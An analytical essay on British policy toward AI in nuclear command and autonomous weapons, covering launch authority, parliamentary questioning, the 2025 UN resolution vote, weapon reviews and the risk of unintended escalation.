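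The UK government's *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025), written for the NPT's other members, says that only the Prime Minister can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons, and that this "ensures that political control is always maintained". On that reading, Britain keeps its pledge as long as only the Prime Minister can authorise their use.

### From a decision in London to a launch

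John Gower, a retired rear admiral, used to be the ministry's senior policy officer for British NC3. Using only information that was already public, Gower (2019), in *United Kingdom*, described how an order would reach a submarine:

1. A small group of ministers and officials advises the Prime Minister. The armed forces have no formal say in whether to launch, and advise only on whether they can carry out a particular option.
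2. The Prime Minister chooses the targets and the launch time, and authenticates the order at one of several secure sites in and around London. The main one is deep beneath the Ministry of Defence.
3. Two authorised people handle the message at every stage. They send it by several radio routes, at least one of which should survive a nuclear attack on Britain.
4. On the submarine, two officers authenticate and decode it. Neither of them is the captain.
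5. The submarine moves into position and fires at the time ordered.

Nobody can redirect or destroy a missile after launch, so Gower expected officials to advise a doubtful prime minister to delay the order until the last safe moment.

Two arrangements deal with the death of the Prime Minister. In a crisis, the Prime Minister can name deputies who would take over nuclear decisions. Each prime minister also writes a secret letter to the captain of every submarine, with instructions for what to do if an attack has destroyed the government and its means of sending orders. The captain may open it only after a long series of checks. The letters make it harder for an enemy to escape retaliation by killing Britain's leaders. An automatic "dead hand" launch system would serve the same purpose, so the letters remove one reason for automation.

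They also make the Prime Minister's control less direct than the pledge suggests. A naval officer would have to judge whether Britain had been destroyed, and the submarine carries all the information it needs to fire. British missiles have no locks that require a code from London, so only procedure and the crew's discipline guard against an unauthorised launch.

Robert Forsyth, who served as second-in-command and captain in Britain's earlier Polaris submarines, disputed parts of this account in a reply published with it. He argued that a captain has a legal duty to consider whether an order to fire is lawful, so the military does have a role in the decision. He also disclosed that he and a fellow officer had agreed not to fire unless they had positive signs that Britain was under attack. Gower called this insubordination and said it had left "a gaping hole" in British and NATO security.

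The disagreement between Forsyth and Gower matters for the pledge, although neither was writing about AI. Forsyth wanted officers to be able to stop a launch they thought was wrong. Gower thought an officer who did so would be defying the elected government. If political control means that subordinates carry out the Prime Minister's orders, a machine that always obeyed would provide it better than Forsyth did. The pledge therefore doesn't protect the independent judgement of officers like Forsyth or Petrov.

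### How much time a prime minister has

In the 2025 draft report, the UK government said Britain delivers its nuclear weapons only by submarine and always keeps at least one of its four submarines at sea. Submarines on patrol are at several days' notice to fire, and Britain has not targeted its missiles at any state since 1994. The government wrote that these measures "lengthen the decision-making timeline and reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation".

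Britain therefore has less reason to automate a launch than a state that might have to fire its missiles before an attack destroyed them.

However, notice to fire measures the submarine's readiness and does not guarantee anyone time to think. According to Gower, the Prime Minister can shorten the notice in a crisis and send the crew targets by radio. Crews also spend part of each patrol at very high readiness for practice. The notice of "several days" therefore applies in calm conditions. A false alarm would be most dangerous in a crisis, when the submarine might be ready to fire much sooner.

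A prime minister's freedom to wait would depend on Britain's armed submarine staying hidden. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, warns that AI used to find and track nuclear forces could make states doubt that their own forces would survive, giving them a reason to strike first. Britain would be particularly vulnerable because it may have only one armed submarine at sea. A prime minister who believed that an enemy had found it might feel almost as much pressure to act quickly as a leader whose missiles were in silos.

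Britain's reliance on submarines also does little to make AI less appealing for intelligence and planning. The missiles have no preset targets, so officials would have to choose them in a crisis, and software might help them do it faster. Saltini (2023) found in *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* that British official papers presented AI as particularly valuable for nuclear-related intelligence and surveillance. The same papers insisted on human political control but did not explore how Britain might use AI in its nuclear weapon systems.

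### What ministers would tell Parliament

On 6 March 2023, five weeks after the House appointed him to the Committee, the former Defence Secretary Lord Browne of Ladyton asked the government whether Britain would conduct a "failsafe review" of its nuclear systems, as the United States was planning to do. The American review would be an independent examination of the country's nuclear weapons, its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and its warning systems. Lord Browne said it was meant to reduce the chance of a blunder or miscalculation, particularly from cyber threats.

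Baroness Goldie, the defence minister, replied that she had "absolute confidence" in the British deterrent but would not discuss in detail how the government checked it, according to Hansard's *Nuclear Weapons* (2023). Lord Browne suggested raising the idea with France, since the Prime Minister was about to meet President Macron, but Goldie instead described existing cooperation with France. When Baroness Jolly asked whether and when Britain would hold its own review, Goldie said again that the existing structures were robust.

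She pointed out that the Americans had apparently last held such a review in 1991. This is a fair reply to any suggestion that Britain had fallen behind its ally, but a weaker argument against holding a review now, because a system that was sound in 1991 has since faced three decades of change in computing and hacking. The minister did say that Britain was always willing to look at what other nations did.

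Lord Reid of Cardowan, another former Defence Secretary, said that "human override" had prevented catastrophe several times, and that growing complexity and reliance on AI were making such overrides harder. He asked for an assurance that the government was giving the matter the highest priority. Baroness Goldie called this a very important question and repeated the pledge almost word for word from the 2022 strategy.

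Lord Reid had asked whether people would still be able to stop a mistake, but the pledge covers only who makes the political decision. The minister added that "very robust procedures" would stop an unauthorised intervention. This did not address Lord Reid's concern either, because an authorised officer could still trust a faulty machine. The ministry gave the Committee much the same answer eleven months later.

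Lord Coaker, then speaking for the Labour opposition, asked in the same exchange what part Britain had played in the American review. By February 2025 he was a defence minister, and he received a written question about what work was under way to integrate AI into NC3, who was doing it, and whether the government had commissioned research to identify and manage high-risk uses. In his answer, *Nuclear Weapons* (HL4966; Coaker, 2025), he said that under long-standing policy the government did not discuss nuclear command in detail. He repeated the pledge and said that research into the risks of AI "in sensitive applications" was under way.

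The answer shows that such research existed, but "sensitive applications" may or may not include nuclear command. Coaker did not say who was doing the research, and he neither confirmed nor denied that Britain was using AI in NC3.

Secrecy is easier to justify for the details of a nuclear network than for a rule about what a person must do. The government has disclosed such rules before. In 2008 the Cabinet Office helped the BBC make a radio programme about how a prime minister would order a launch, which made public some previously secret procedures. Gower could later write openly that two people must handle every firing message. A minister could similarly say whether a person must check every warning that reaches the Prime Minister.

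### Encouraging other nuclear states

The ministry gave the Committee no examples of how Britain was "actively encouraging" other nuclear states to match its pledge. The best evidence of this from before the response is a 2022 joint working paper, in which Britain, France and the United States offered their wording for the whole NPT conference to endorse.

Later in 2024, Britain co-hosted a summit in South Korea on the responsible military use of AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, the summit's outcome document repeated the wider wording about "informing and executing" decisions. Pakistan endorsed the document, so at least one nuclear-armed state outside the Western alliance accepted that wording.

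The United States made the more direct public appeal to Russia and China. In 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, urged both to declare that only humans would make decisions on nuclear use, and said that Britain and France had already done so, according to The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*. The UK government's *United Kingdom perspectives on the opportunities and challenges to international peace*, which set out its views on military AI for the United Nations in 2025, repeated Britain's own nuclear pledge but dropped the call for others to match it.

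Other nuclear states have nevertheless made similar statements. The table uses the wording collected by the Arms Control Association.

| State | Commitment | Covers the information given to leaders? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions (restated May 2026) | Yes |
| France | The joint wording of 2022, noted again in its report for the 2026 NPT conference | Yes |
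| Britain | Human political control; also the joint wording of 2022 | Only in the joint wording |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (with the United States, November 2024) | Not stated |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play a "decisive role", with strict oversight by top leaders (2026) | Not stated |
| India | Nuclear decisions will remain under human control (February 2026) | Not stated |
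| Pakistan | The outcome document of the 2024 summit | Yes |

Only Israel and North Korea are missing from the list. This is a success for the idea, but it is hard to know how much credit Britain deserves. An American national commission had recommended such declarations in January 2021, before Britain published its pledge. China's declaration came out of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi, and Russia made its own in a national report. The Arms Control Association notes that the major nuclear states have no agreed definitions and are not discussing how to apply the principle. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) describes national positions as unclear, although human control is widely discussed.

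### The 2025 vote at the United Nations

Britain opposed the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command that Mexico proposed in autumn 2025. In the resolution, the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight. It also urged nuclear-weapon states that had not yet done so to publish policies affirming that nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems containing AI will remain under human control and will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It asked these states to report voluntarily on how they carry out the policies, "without prejudice to national security". In the preamble, it took note of the commitment Britain and France had already made.

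Britain, the United States, France and Russia were the four states that asked for votes on the resolution, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). The Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour in the full Assembly. Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained, RSIS reports.

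France explained the committee vote for itself and the other two Western nuclear powers, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their *Explanation of vote* (2025) contains only one objection to this resolution, about AI's potential benefits. The three countries then repeated their wording from 2022.

The objection has some basis. The Assembly mentioned the benefits of AI for disarmament, such as checking that states have kept their promises, but not the possible benefits for nuclear command. Other governments had similar reservations but did not vote against the resolution. In the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Japan said it had abstained because risks and opportunities need to be balanced. Switzerland had voted in favour, although it thought the resolution could have shown better how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war,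 and had abstained only on a paragraph about AI's technical flaws. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition in search of agreement and that the nuclear-weapon states had still not supported the resolution.

Britain might have done better to object that the General Assembly's demand was too broad. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of whole NC3 systems, whereas the joint promise covers only "critical" actions. A strict reading could require a person to oversee software that only routes messages around a damaged relay. But the three governments did not make this argument, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding.

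Britain's vote is hard to reconcile with its claim to be "actively encouraging" other nuclear-weapon states to make this kind of commitment, because the resolution it opposed urged them to publish one. Britain may have objected only to the drafting, but it could have expressed that objection by abstaining, without opposing the request.

### The 2026 treaty conference

The next NPT review conference took place in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. Britain was then chairing the P5 process, the regular talks among the five nuclear-weapon states, as the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) explains. Participants at a parliamentary forum in London heard in March that Britain could use its role as chair to support work on human control over nuclear operations, according to British Pugwash's *Non-Verbatim Record of Meeting* (2026).

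In February, Doughty (2026), the Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that Britain's national report demonstrated its commitment to its treaty obligations. In its summary of the *UK National Report for the 11th Review Conference* (2026), the government said it hoped for consensus on how to strengthen "transparency and accountability" over the next review cycle. Regular reports on AI in nuclear command would fit that aim well, but the summary does not mention AI.

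The conference ended without consensus for the third consecutive time. A minister told the Lords on 9 July that its president had not put forward the final text because the United States clearly would not back it. She said the problem was an omission from the text, not a disagreement over its substance. Nobody mentioned AI in the exchange, which is recorded in Hansard's *Review Conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026). Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, was harsher, saying that all five nuclear-weapon states had methodically forced out any commitment to begin disarmament negotiations.

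Kimball also said that the major nuclear-weapon states had not held sustained talks on how each planned to put human control into practice. Britain had just chaired the group where they could have done so. As chair, it could not make rivals talk, and its diplomats may have tried in private. But all five states had published some promise of human control by the time of the conference, so Britain could have proposed that they compare what those promises covered. This would not have required any of them to give up a weapon or make a new commitment.

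## Whether human control and the laws of war answer the worry about escalation

For non-nuclear weapons, the UK Ministry of Defence offers a general assurance that people will control them and use them lawfully. Its response to the Committee said that international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, already prohibits the "irresponsible and unethical behaviours and outcomes" that concerned the Committee. That is a fair answer about attacks on civilians but a poor one about escalation, which IHL does not prohibit. For example, a warship's captain can lawfully authorise shooting down a military aircraft, and doing so can still start a war.

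### Human involvement over a weapon's life

The ministry's standard is "context-appropriate human involvement", which includes every point at which authorised, qualified and experienced people use their judgement "to influence, direct or limit" what a system does. The standard does not require a person to approve each shot. How much involvement a weapon needs depends on its purpose, its surroundings, the threat and the risk that it will not behave as intended.

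James Cartlidge, the defence procurement minister, explained the standard to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 7 September 2023, using the Navy's Phalanx gun. With him were Paul Lincoln, the ministry's second most senior official, and Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, deputy commander of Strategic Command. Put together with the controls listed in the response, their account of such a gun's life runs roughly like this:

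- Design: engineers program the situations in which the gun will fire.
- Limits set in advance: commanders decide what it may engage, within their orders on the use of force.
- Activation: the captain switches it on when a threat seems to justify it.
- Monitoring: the crew watches how it performs.
- Review: the Navy reports on what happened, investigates mistakes and updates the system.

The standard is flexible for good reason, since a missile defence system and a drone over a city need different controls, but a standard this flexible is also hard to fail. Noam Lubell, a law professor at the University of Essex, told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that he could describe 20 contexts in which appropriate involvement might mean 20 different things. He thought the ministry's general position was reasonable and wanted detailed guidance on each case. In September 2022 a minister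 said that officials were still developing the concept, according to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022). In February 2024 the ministry was still researching how best to apply it.

The Committee asked for human control at every stage of a weapon's life (conclusion 11) and in every AI-enabled autonomous weapon that Britain deploys (conclusion 24). The ministry replied that it had already made this commitment, so both answers restate existing policy. It also "entirely" agreed that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Accountability matters, but it mostly determines who is responsible after a weapon has fired.

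### What an Article 36 review checks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges a state to decide whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. In Britain, lawyers and other staff at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre in Shrivenham carry out these reviews. They check that the weapon can do what its designers intended and that forces could use it lawfully. A weapon that nobody could aim at a military target would fail the review. Cartlidge had no figures for how long reviews take, but said an urgent one could be very quick and a complex one far slower.

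Weapons that learn are harder to review. Taniel Yusef, a visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee in June that after enough updates, a weapon is no longer the one that the lawyers reviewed. Copinger-Symes later said the ministry was looking at ways to reassess learning systems in the field, but was "probably not there yet". Lord Browne asked whether a "black box", a system that even its builders do not understand, could pass a review. Lincoln replied that people must understand how a system operates and that it must take "safe and repeatable steps". This suggests that a black box would have difficulty passing, though he did not say that it would fail.

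The Committee wanted the ministry to show Parliament that its reviews could cope with this, and to set thresholds for a new review (conclusion 22). The ministry said a fresh review "would be appropriate" after a material change, and that its process would need to adapt to AI. Drone Wars' *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) welcomed that as an encouraging admission. The ministry named no thresholds, so the recommendation counts as accepted in part.

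Even a perfect weapon review would reveal little about escalation, because reviewers examine the weapon, usually before it enters service, while the danger of a particular shot depends on where the ship is, whose aircraft is approaching and what the two governments have recently said to each other. In *AI in Weapons Systems Evidence*, a written submission to the inquiry, Breeze (2023) similarly argued that the legal difficulty lies more in how forces operate autonomous weapons than in developing them. A review could still help by recording, for example, that a gun cannot tell a crewed aircraft from a missile, so that commanders know where not to leave it in automatic mode.

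### Lord Fairfax's swarm

In the September session, Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked whether defensive systems might be more acceptable than offensive ones. Cartlidge said the same law applied to both. Lincoln warned against a "binary conclusion" and preferred to apply the four principles of IHL: necessity, distinction between military and civilian targets, proportionality, and humanity, which forbids unnecessary suffering.

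Lord Fairfax then asked whether a lack of human involvement would make a weapon unacceptable even if it complied with IHL. Cartlidge answered that such a weapon would be fully autonomous, and that Britain had none and did not intend to have any. His answer left open whether human involvement is a separate requirement or only a means of obeying the law.

Near the end, Lord Fairfax imagined 100,000 small drones attacking Britain and someone releasing a defensive swarm that decides for itself how to engage them. "Would that all be fine?" he asked. Cartlidge called the question hypothetical but said that designers would set very tight limits, and that within them the swarm would arguably be compatible with the standard. When Lord Fairfax insisted that the defensive drones were fully autonomous once released, Lincoln referred again to the system's life cycle and gave the real example of the American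 Patriot system in Ukraine, which was destroying incoming Russian weapons with a speed and precision that people could not match.

Escalation is less of a worry in both examples because Ukraine was already at war, Lord Fairfax's Britain was already under mass attack, and the defences were hitting machines. Patriot has also made mistakes. Laura Nolan, a software engineer who left Google over its military work, had reminded the Committee in June of its "friendly-fire incidents". During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Britain and the United States remained allies, but a rival might react differently to the same mistake.

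None of the session's 26 questions, numbered 165 to 190, was about escalation or nuclear command. Cartlidge mentioned the nuclear deterrent only in passing, as a weapon that Britain had developed while obeying international law. Members had asked other witnesses about escalation for months, but they did not ask the minister about it in public, so they share some of the blame for how little the ministry later wrote about it.

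### An aircraft in the strait

In a hypothetical case, a British frigate is escorting tankers through a strait that a neighbouring state is threatening to close. The two countries are not at war. After a warning of a possible missile attack, the captain switches the ship's gun to automatic. The gun will then fire at anything within two kilometres that is flying towards the ship below 300 metres and faster than 200 metres a second. A pilot from the neighbouring air force, under orders to intimidate the frigate, flies low and straight at it at 250 metres a second. The gun fires when the aircraft is eight seconds from passing overhead, killing the pilot.

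The gun had passed its Article 36 review and worked as its designers intended. People were involved at every stage. A military aircraft is a military target, and no civilian was hurt, so the shot would probably satisfy the main principles of IHL.

IHL might not apply, because it governs armed conflicts and lawyers disagree about whether a single clash counts as one. If it did not, Britain would have to rely on the law about when states may use force, and argue that the captain reasonably believed an attack was imminent and acted in self-defence. This law bears more directly on escalation, because it limits a state to the force it needs to defend itself. The ministry did not mention it when defending its approach to autonomous weapons. Lubell told the Committee that the debate had largely neglected the decision to go to war, although his own worry was about governments basing that decision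 on intelligence analysed by AI.

Winning the legal argument might not calm the neighbouring government, whose pilot was killed without having fired. Britain's doctrine of human control could even make the crisis worse. If a person is always responsible, Britain cannot easily blame the shot on a machine error, and the neighbour may conclude that the captain meant to kill. But an apology and compensation are more convincing from a government that accepts responsibility than from one that blames its software.

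Taking the gun off automatic would not remove the risk. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship fired missiles on its captain's order, although Yusef, in a note added to her evidence, cited the shootdown as a mistake by Phalanx. Iran did not go to war with the United States over it, so even a terrible mistake does not always lead to escalation.

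### What limits and orders can do

A defender of the ministry would reply that the controls that make a weapon lawful also give people several chances to prevent a crisis. In the strait, people had such a chance at every stage, though each chance had a drawback.

| Stage | What might have saved the pilot | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Sensors that recognise a crewed aircraft | They may fail in bad weather, or an enemy may fool them |
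| Limits set in advance | A lower height limit, since few pilots fly as low as a sea-skimming missile | A missile diving from above could get through |
| Activation | Leaving the gun off until someone detects a launch | Less time to react, and none if nobody sees the launch |
| Monitoring | A sailor who can stop the gun | The sailor must recognise the aircraft and act before it comes within two kilometres |
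| Review | New settings after an earlier near miss | No help the first time |

Raising the speed limit would not have helped much, because many anti-ship missiles fly about as fast as a jet. Monitoring is also less effective than it sounds. Nolan told the Committee that people supervise machines very badly, particularly machines that are usually right, because the work is so boring. She recommended giving people an active part in the task.

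The strongest part of the reply concerns rules of engagement, the orders that set out when the military may use force. These can take account of politics, which an Article 36 review cannot. Forces News' *Turning the tide* reports that John Healey, as Defence Secretary, changed the Royal Navy's rules to let it monitor and track Russian warships differently. A minister could also tell captains to keep automatic weapons switched off near a particular rival's aircraft. Cartlidge sent the Committee a releasable version of the British manual on these rules. Parliament published its first part as *Annex 1 to letter from James Cartlidge MP* (2023) on 28 November, three days before the Committee's report came out. In its response, the ministry mentioned rules of engagement as a way to achieve "strategic military effect" and assign accountability, but did not say that they also help prevent unwanted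 wars.

Somebody still has to turn such orders into settings for a machine. A captain can judge whether an approaching pilot seems hostile or merely reckless, but Lubell said that existing systems could not recognise hostile intent. Circumstances can also change before anyone updates the settings. Yusef gave the example of a negotiation at the United Nations that suddenly changes the situation in which a weapon is operating. If the two governments agreed a truce, the frigate's gun would keep using its old settings until someone on board changed them.

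Nolan told a story she had heard from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, which shows how a human order can go wrong even with very simple automation. Two navy pilots were exercising on their way to another base, and one was supposed to fire a dummy missile. The pilot selected the right tube and fired. The aircraft's software found that something was obstructing that tube and switched to another, which held a live missile. The software had no way to detect that this was an exercise.

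Lord Houghton, the former Chief of the Defence Staff, proposed barring any weapon whose behaviour a commander could not predict, and keeping human control over the rest. That would exclude some dangerous systems, but it would allow the frigate's gun, because the gun did exactly what it was set to do and only the pilot was unpredictable. Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations at the University of Southampton, told Houghton that caution could be a military advantage if it kept Britain away from systems in which hostilities are "initiated or escalated at AI speed".

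### More autonomy at sea

In paragraph 19 of its response, the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that an engagement at sea or high-speed air defence "might warrant a greater degree of autonomous functioning" than fighting in a city. This distinction makes sense if the main danger is to civilians. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), likewise recommended confining autonomous weapons to places without civilians and to targets such as incoming projectiles and enemy equipment.

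An empty stretch of ocean may be the safest place to use an autonomous weapon under IHL, but it may also be one of the easiest places to start a war with one. Rival forces, some of them nuclear-armed, meet every week in peacetime at sea and in the air above it, whereas a city where British troops are fighting is usually already at war. The ICRC's limits would not necessarily prevent a weapon from starting a war in this way, since a crewed fighter is also enemy equipment.

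The ministry's remark covers both missiles and crewed aircraft, but it is much stronger for missiles, because shooting one down kills nobody. Nolan added that the crews of most defensive systems are beside the weapon and "can look out the window", and she warned against drawing lessons from those systems for weapons that roam and choose targets. The ministry could have limited its remark to defences against uncrewed weapons, or said that crewed aircraft need more human involvement.

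### A pledge without a definition

The Committee thought that Britain could not make sensible policy on autonomous weapons, or take a full part in international talks, without defining them. Ministers have changed their reasons for refusing to do so. In written evidence that UK Parliament quotes, the ministry said that the terms had acquired meanings "beyond their literal interpretation" and that a narrow definition could soon be out of date. In September 2023 Cartlidge read out the American definition and called it helpful, and Lincoln said that having a definition was "not necessarily a bad thing" if it was not too constraining.

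The ministry refused five months later. In paragraphs 8 to 11 it dropped the argument about dates and relied mainly on its fear that a definition would lead to a treaty banning some weapons. It said that Russia's war in Ukraine made this the worst possible time, and that adversaries would use such a treaty to hold Britain back while ignoring it themselves. It also objected that a ban could cover weapons because of their potential alone.

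This last objection has some force, but if the ministry had accepted the Committee's definition, it might have had to withdraw its promise that Britain had no "fully autonomous" weapons. Cartlidge had made that promise repeatedly, and said that Phalanx did not count because a person must switch it on. The Committee's definition considers only what a weapon can do "once activated", so who switches the gun on makes no difference, and Phalanx might well qualify. Lincoln suggested calling a weapon fully autonomous only if no human is accountable for it. Hardly any real weapon would meet either his test or the minister's, so the promise rules out very little.

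The ministry had been in a similar position before. Its old definition required a machine to understand "higher-level intent". The 2018 Lords committee on AI called this out of step with most of NATO, according to PoliticsHome's *Government risks ‘stumbling into dangerous territory’ over the use of ‘killer robots’*.

Some people outside the ministry also doubted that a definition would help. Lubell told the Committee that most definitions would include missiles in use since the 1980s, and that they focus on autonomy, although the AI that finds targets may matter more. In the April 2024 House of Lords debate, Earl Attlee, a Conservative, was "relaxed" about the refusal to adopt a definition because one might exclude unforeseen developments. Lord Browne asked how Britain could help regulate these weapons without "even provisional words" for them.

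Hinds suggested a way to address the ministry's main fear. The ICRC's definition is broad enough to include the air defences on warships, but the ICRC does not want to ban everything the definition covers. It uses the definition to identify weapons that need rules, and proposes prohibiting only those that are unpredictable or that target people. A government could do the same, although campaigners could still ask for wider bans.

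In conclusion 18, the committee told the government not to use "AI-enabled AWS" in ways that might cause unintended escalation. The government's refusal to define AWS makes any promise about escalation harder to check, because neither Parliament nor a rival state can tell which British weapons the promise would cover.

But the ministry does not need a general definition to set a limit. It could write a rule about one function, as Lubell preferred. For example, if a weapon can fire without a further human decision, the rule could require settings that prevent it from targeting crewed aircraft outside an armed conflict, unless a minister has approved otherwise. The rule would apply to both an old naval gun and a new drone, and it would not provide a definition that anyone could base a treaty on. The ministry's reasons for refusing to define autonomous weapons therefore do not explain why it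 offered no limit on escalation.

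## How Parliament pressed the ministry after its response

When the House of Lords debated the Committee's report on 19 April 2024, Baroness Hodgson of Abinger asked whether faster analysis would "fuel escalation" by leaving people too little time to consider the consequences. The Earl of Minto replied for the Ministry of Defence but did not answer her question. MPs and peers have raised AI weapons several times since, mostly under a Labour government, but they have usually asked about law, accountability or industry.

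### The debate of April 2024

Sixteen peers spoke that Friday afternoon. According to Hansard (2024), three of them, all former members of the Committee, mentioned escalation by name. Lord Lisvane mentioned it only in connection with nuclear command, where he feared that AI could make nuclear use more likely in a crisis. Lord Clement-Jones, who had proposed the inquiry, listed "escalation and proliferation of conflict" first among the serious risks of autonomous weapons. He then asked the minister seven questions, on subjects such as a treaty, a definition and the law on AI targeting, but none about escalation.

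Baroness Hodgson's example was the closest to the Committee's evidence about speed. She cited Lavender, an Israeli system that had reportedly identified thousands of targets in Gaza, with a person considering each one for 20 seconds. The main worry about Lavender is the danger to civilians, but it is also relevant to escalation, because an officer with 20 seconds for each target has no time to think about how another government might react to the strike.

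Viscount Waverley, who had not sat on the Committee, described the problem of escalation much as the witnesses had, though he did not use the word. He expected war to be fought at machine speed, with an advantage for whoever moved first. He wanted states to agree that people would always command the use of lethal force, and to set up emergency channels of communication. A government whose drone had malfunctioned could use such a channel to explain the accident before the other side fired back, though this would work only if the other side believed the explanation.

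Nobody mentioned conclusion 18, the recommendation against using autonomous weapons in ways that might cause unintended escalation. Lord Lisvane said he wanted more from the government on five subjects: a definition, a treaty, accountability to Parliament, AI in nuclear command, and procurement. Lord Browne had questioned ministers about nuclear safety the year before, but this time he spent his whole speech on the missing definition. He reminded the minister of two witnesses' evidence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had told the Committee that vagueness was damaging cooperation between governments. Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford philosopher, had warned that it let unscrupulous states develop autonomous weapons without calling them that.

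The ministry's answer to conclusion 18, on escalation, may have escaped criticism partly because it was so vague. A critic would first have had to explain what was missing, whereas peers could quote and dispute the ministry's reasons for refusing a definition.

### Peers who feared too much restraint

Earl Attlee, a Conservative, gave the most detailed example of the afternoon. In it, an officer controlling a drone has read an intelligence report suggesting that the enemy's units are losing cohesion. The drone finds an armoured battalion parked in a tight square in the open, without camouflage, while its soldiers sit around campfires a few hundred metres away. A competent officer would realise that the unit had given up and would not attack it, but an AI system controlling the drone might not realise this. RAND's wargamers had also worried that machines would miss signals that the other side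 wanted to stop fighting.

Attlee nevertheless thought that countries would use such drones. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their operators. He argued that a country fighting for survival would have to let its drones choose their own targets if they could, because otherwise it would lose the war or suffer heavy casualties. Lord Clement-Jones said that Attlee had "in a sense argued against himself", but the two points are consistent, because a desperate government may use a weapon that it knows has poor judgement.

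The argument is strong for a country in Ukraine's position, where an invasion has already caused most of the escalation, though a war against a nuclear power can always get worse. It is much weaker for a British patrol in peacetime, because a crew that loses contact with a drone near a rival's ships can usually let it fly home without firing.

Lord Houghton, the former Chief of the Defence Staff, asked the minister to promise that "undue caution" would not hold back progress. He also said that the use of lethal force was already remarkably well regulated, at least in the armed forces of "more civilised societies", in stark contrast to financial services. In his evidence, Keith Dear had instead treated finance as a model for preventing escalation. Both comparisons are partly right. A British commander works under stricter orders than a trader, but those orders do not bind the other side, whereas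 a market regulator's rules would.

Lord Stevens of Birmingham wanted Parliament to encourage the armed forces to take more risks in trials, within set limits, and said its message to the Royal Navy should be to "continue to proceed with speed". Instead of regulating AI as a separate type of weapon, he recommended a political declaration on responsible military AI that more than 50 countries had endorsed. He acknowledged with regret that Russia and China had not endorsed it. Their absence limits how much the declaration can reduce the risk of escalation, since a dangerous misunderstanding is more likely with those two countries than with an ally.

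The Earl of Erroll thought other countries would use international law to "shackle" Britain while ignoring it themselves, and that Parliament was too slow to scrutinise such a fast-moving subject. Lord Hamilton recalled press reports that an American AI system had killed its operator in a simulation. The Committee asked the United States about this and was told it had never happened. Lord Hamilton said he would have preferred armed forces to share lessons from such mistakes, as airlines do after accidents.

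These peers objected to treaties, definitions and slow procedures, which conclusion 18 did not require. None of them denied that autonomous weapons could cause unintended escalation. A promise from the ministry to assess that risk before deploying a weapon would not have contradicted anything they had said.

### What the Earl of Minto answered

| What peers raised | Who raised it | The minister's reply |
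|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command could make nuclear use more likely, and Britain should lead efforts to ban it | Lord Lisvane | He asked other nuclear states to match Britain's pledge of human political control. He did not discuss the risk or a ban. |
| Faster analysis might fuel escalation | Baroness Hodgson | None |
| Autonomous weapons might escalate conflicts | Lord Clement-Jones | None |
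| Whoever moves first gains an advantage, and states need emergency channels | Viscount Waverley | None on either point, though he spoke generally about international norms |
| A drone might attack troops who have given up | Earl Attlee | He did not address the example, but said that trained people would plan and control every use of AI. |

The Earl of Minto did not use the word "escalation", though the ministry's written response had mentioned research into "inadvertent military escalation". The ministry had also joined the Foreign Office in commissioning RAND's study of AI and strategic competition the month before the debate. The minister could have given Baroness Hodgson a reasonable first answer to her question by mentioning that study.

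The minister went beyond the written response on some other subjects, including the ministry's spending on AI. In February the ministry had called an authoritative total "extremely challenging". In April the minister said that research specifically on AI had cost more than £54 million in the last financial year, and that activities outside "raw research" probably came to about £400 million. The ministry could therefore give a rough total, though the Committee had wanted a figure published every year.

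He also announced that the ministry had published the minutes of all six meetings of its ethics panel, and promised that rules on governance and accountability would follow later that year. He was blunter about a treaty than the ministry had been in writing, saying that agreeing one quickly would be "a gift to our adversaries".

Lord Mitchell, a Labour member of the Committee, had called the government's reply "tepid and, on occasion, wrong". He asked the minister to suggest a way of keeping the subject under continuous review, because the Committee's request for one had been unsuccessful. The minister did not suggest one. He promised to write to Lord Clement-Jones about international compliance, but none of Lord Clement-Jones's questions had been about escalation.

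### Testing the outside criticism

The campaign group Drone Wars UK had called the response "a public relations document" soon after it came out, and said the government had no intention of changing course. This is too harsh on the response as a whole, because the ministry agreed to train the people who operate autonomous weapons, as the Committee had asked, and kept its promise to publish the ethics panel's minutes. The criticism is much fairer for the answers on escalation and nuclear command, where the ministry described work already under way and repeated a pledge from 2022.

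The group was less fair to the government's argument against adopting a definition. It summarised the argument as a claim that a definition would make Britain more vulnerable to Russian military action, and replied "Really?" The ministry had argued that a definition could lead to a treaty, which Britain would obey while Russia ignored it. Each step is open to doubt, especially the first, but the argument is not as absurd as the summary suggests.

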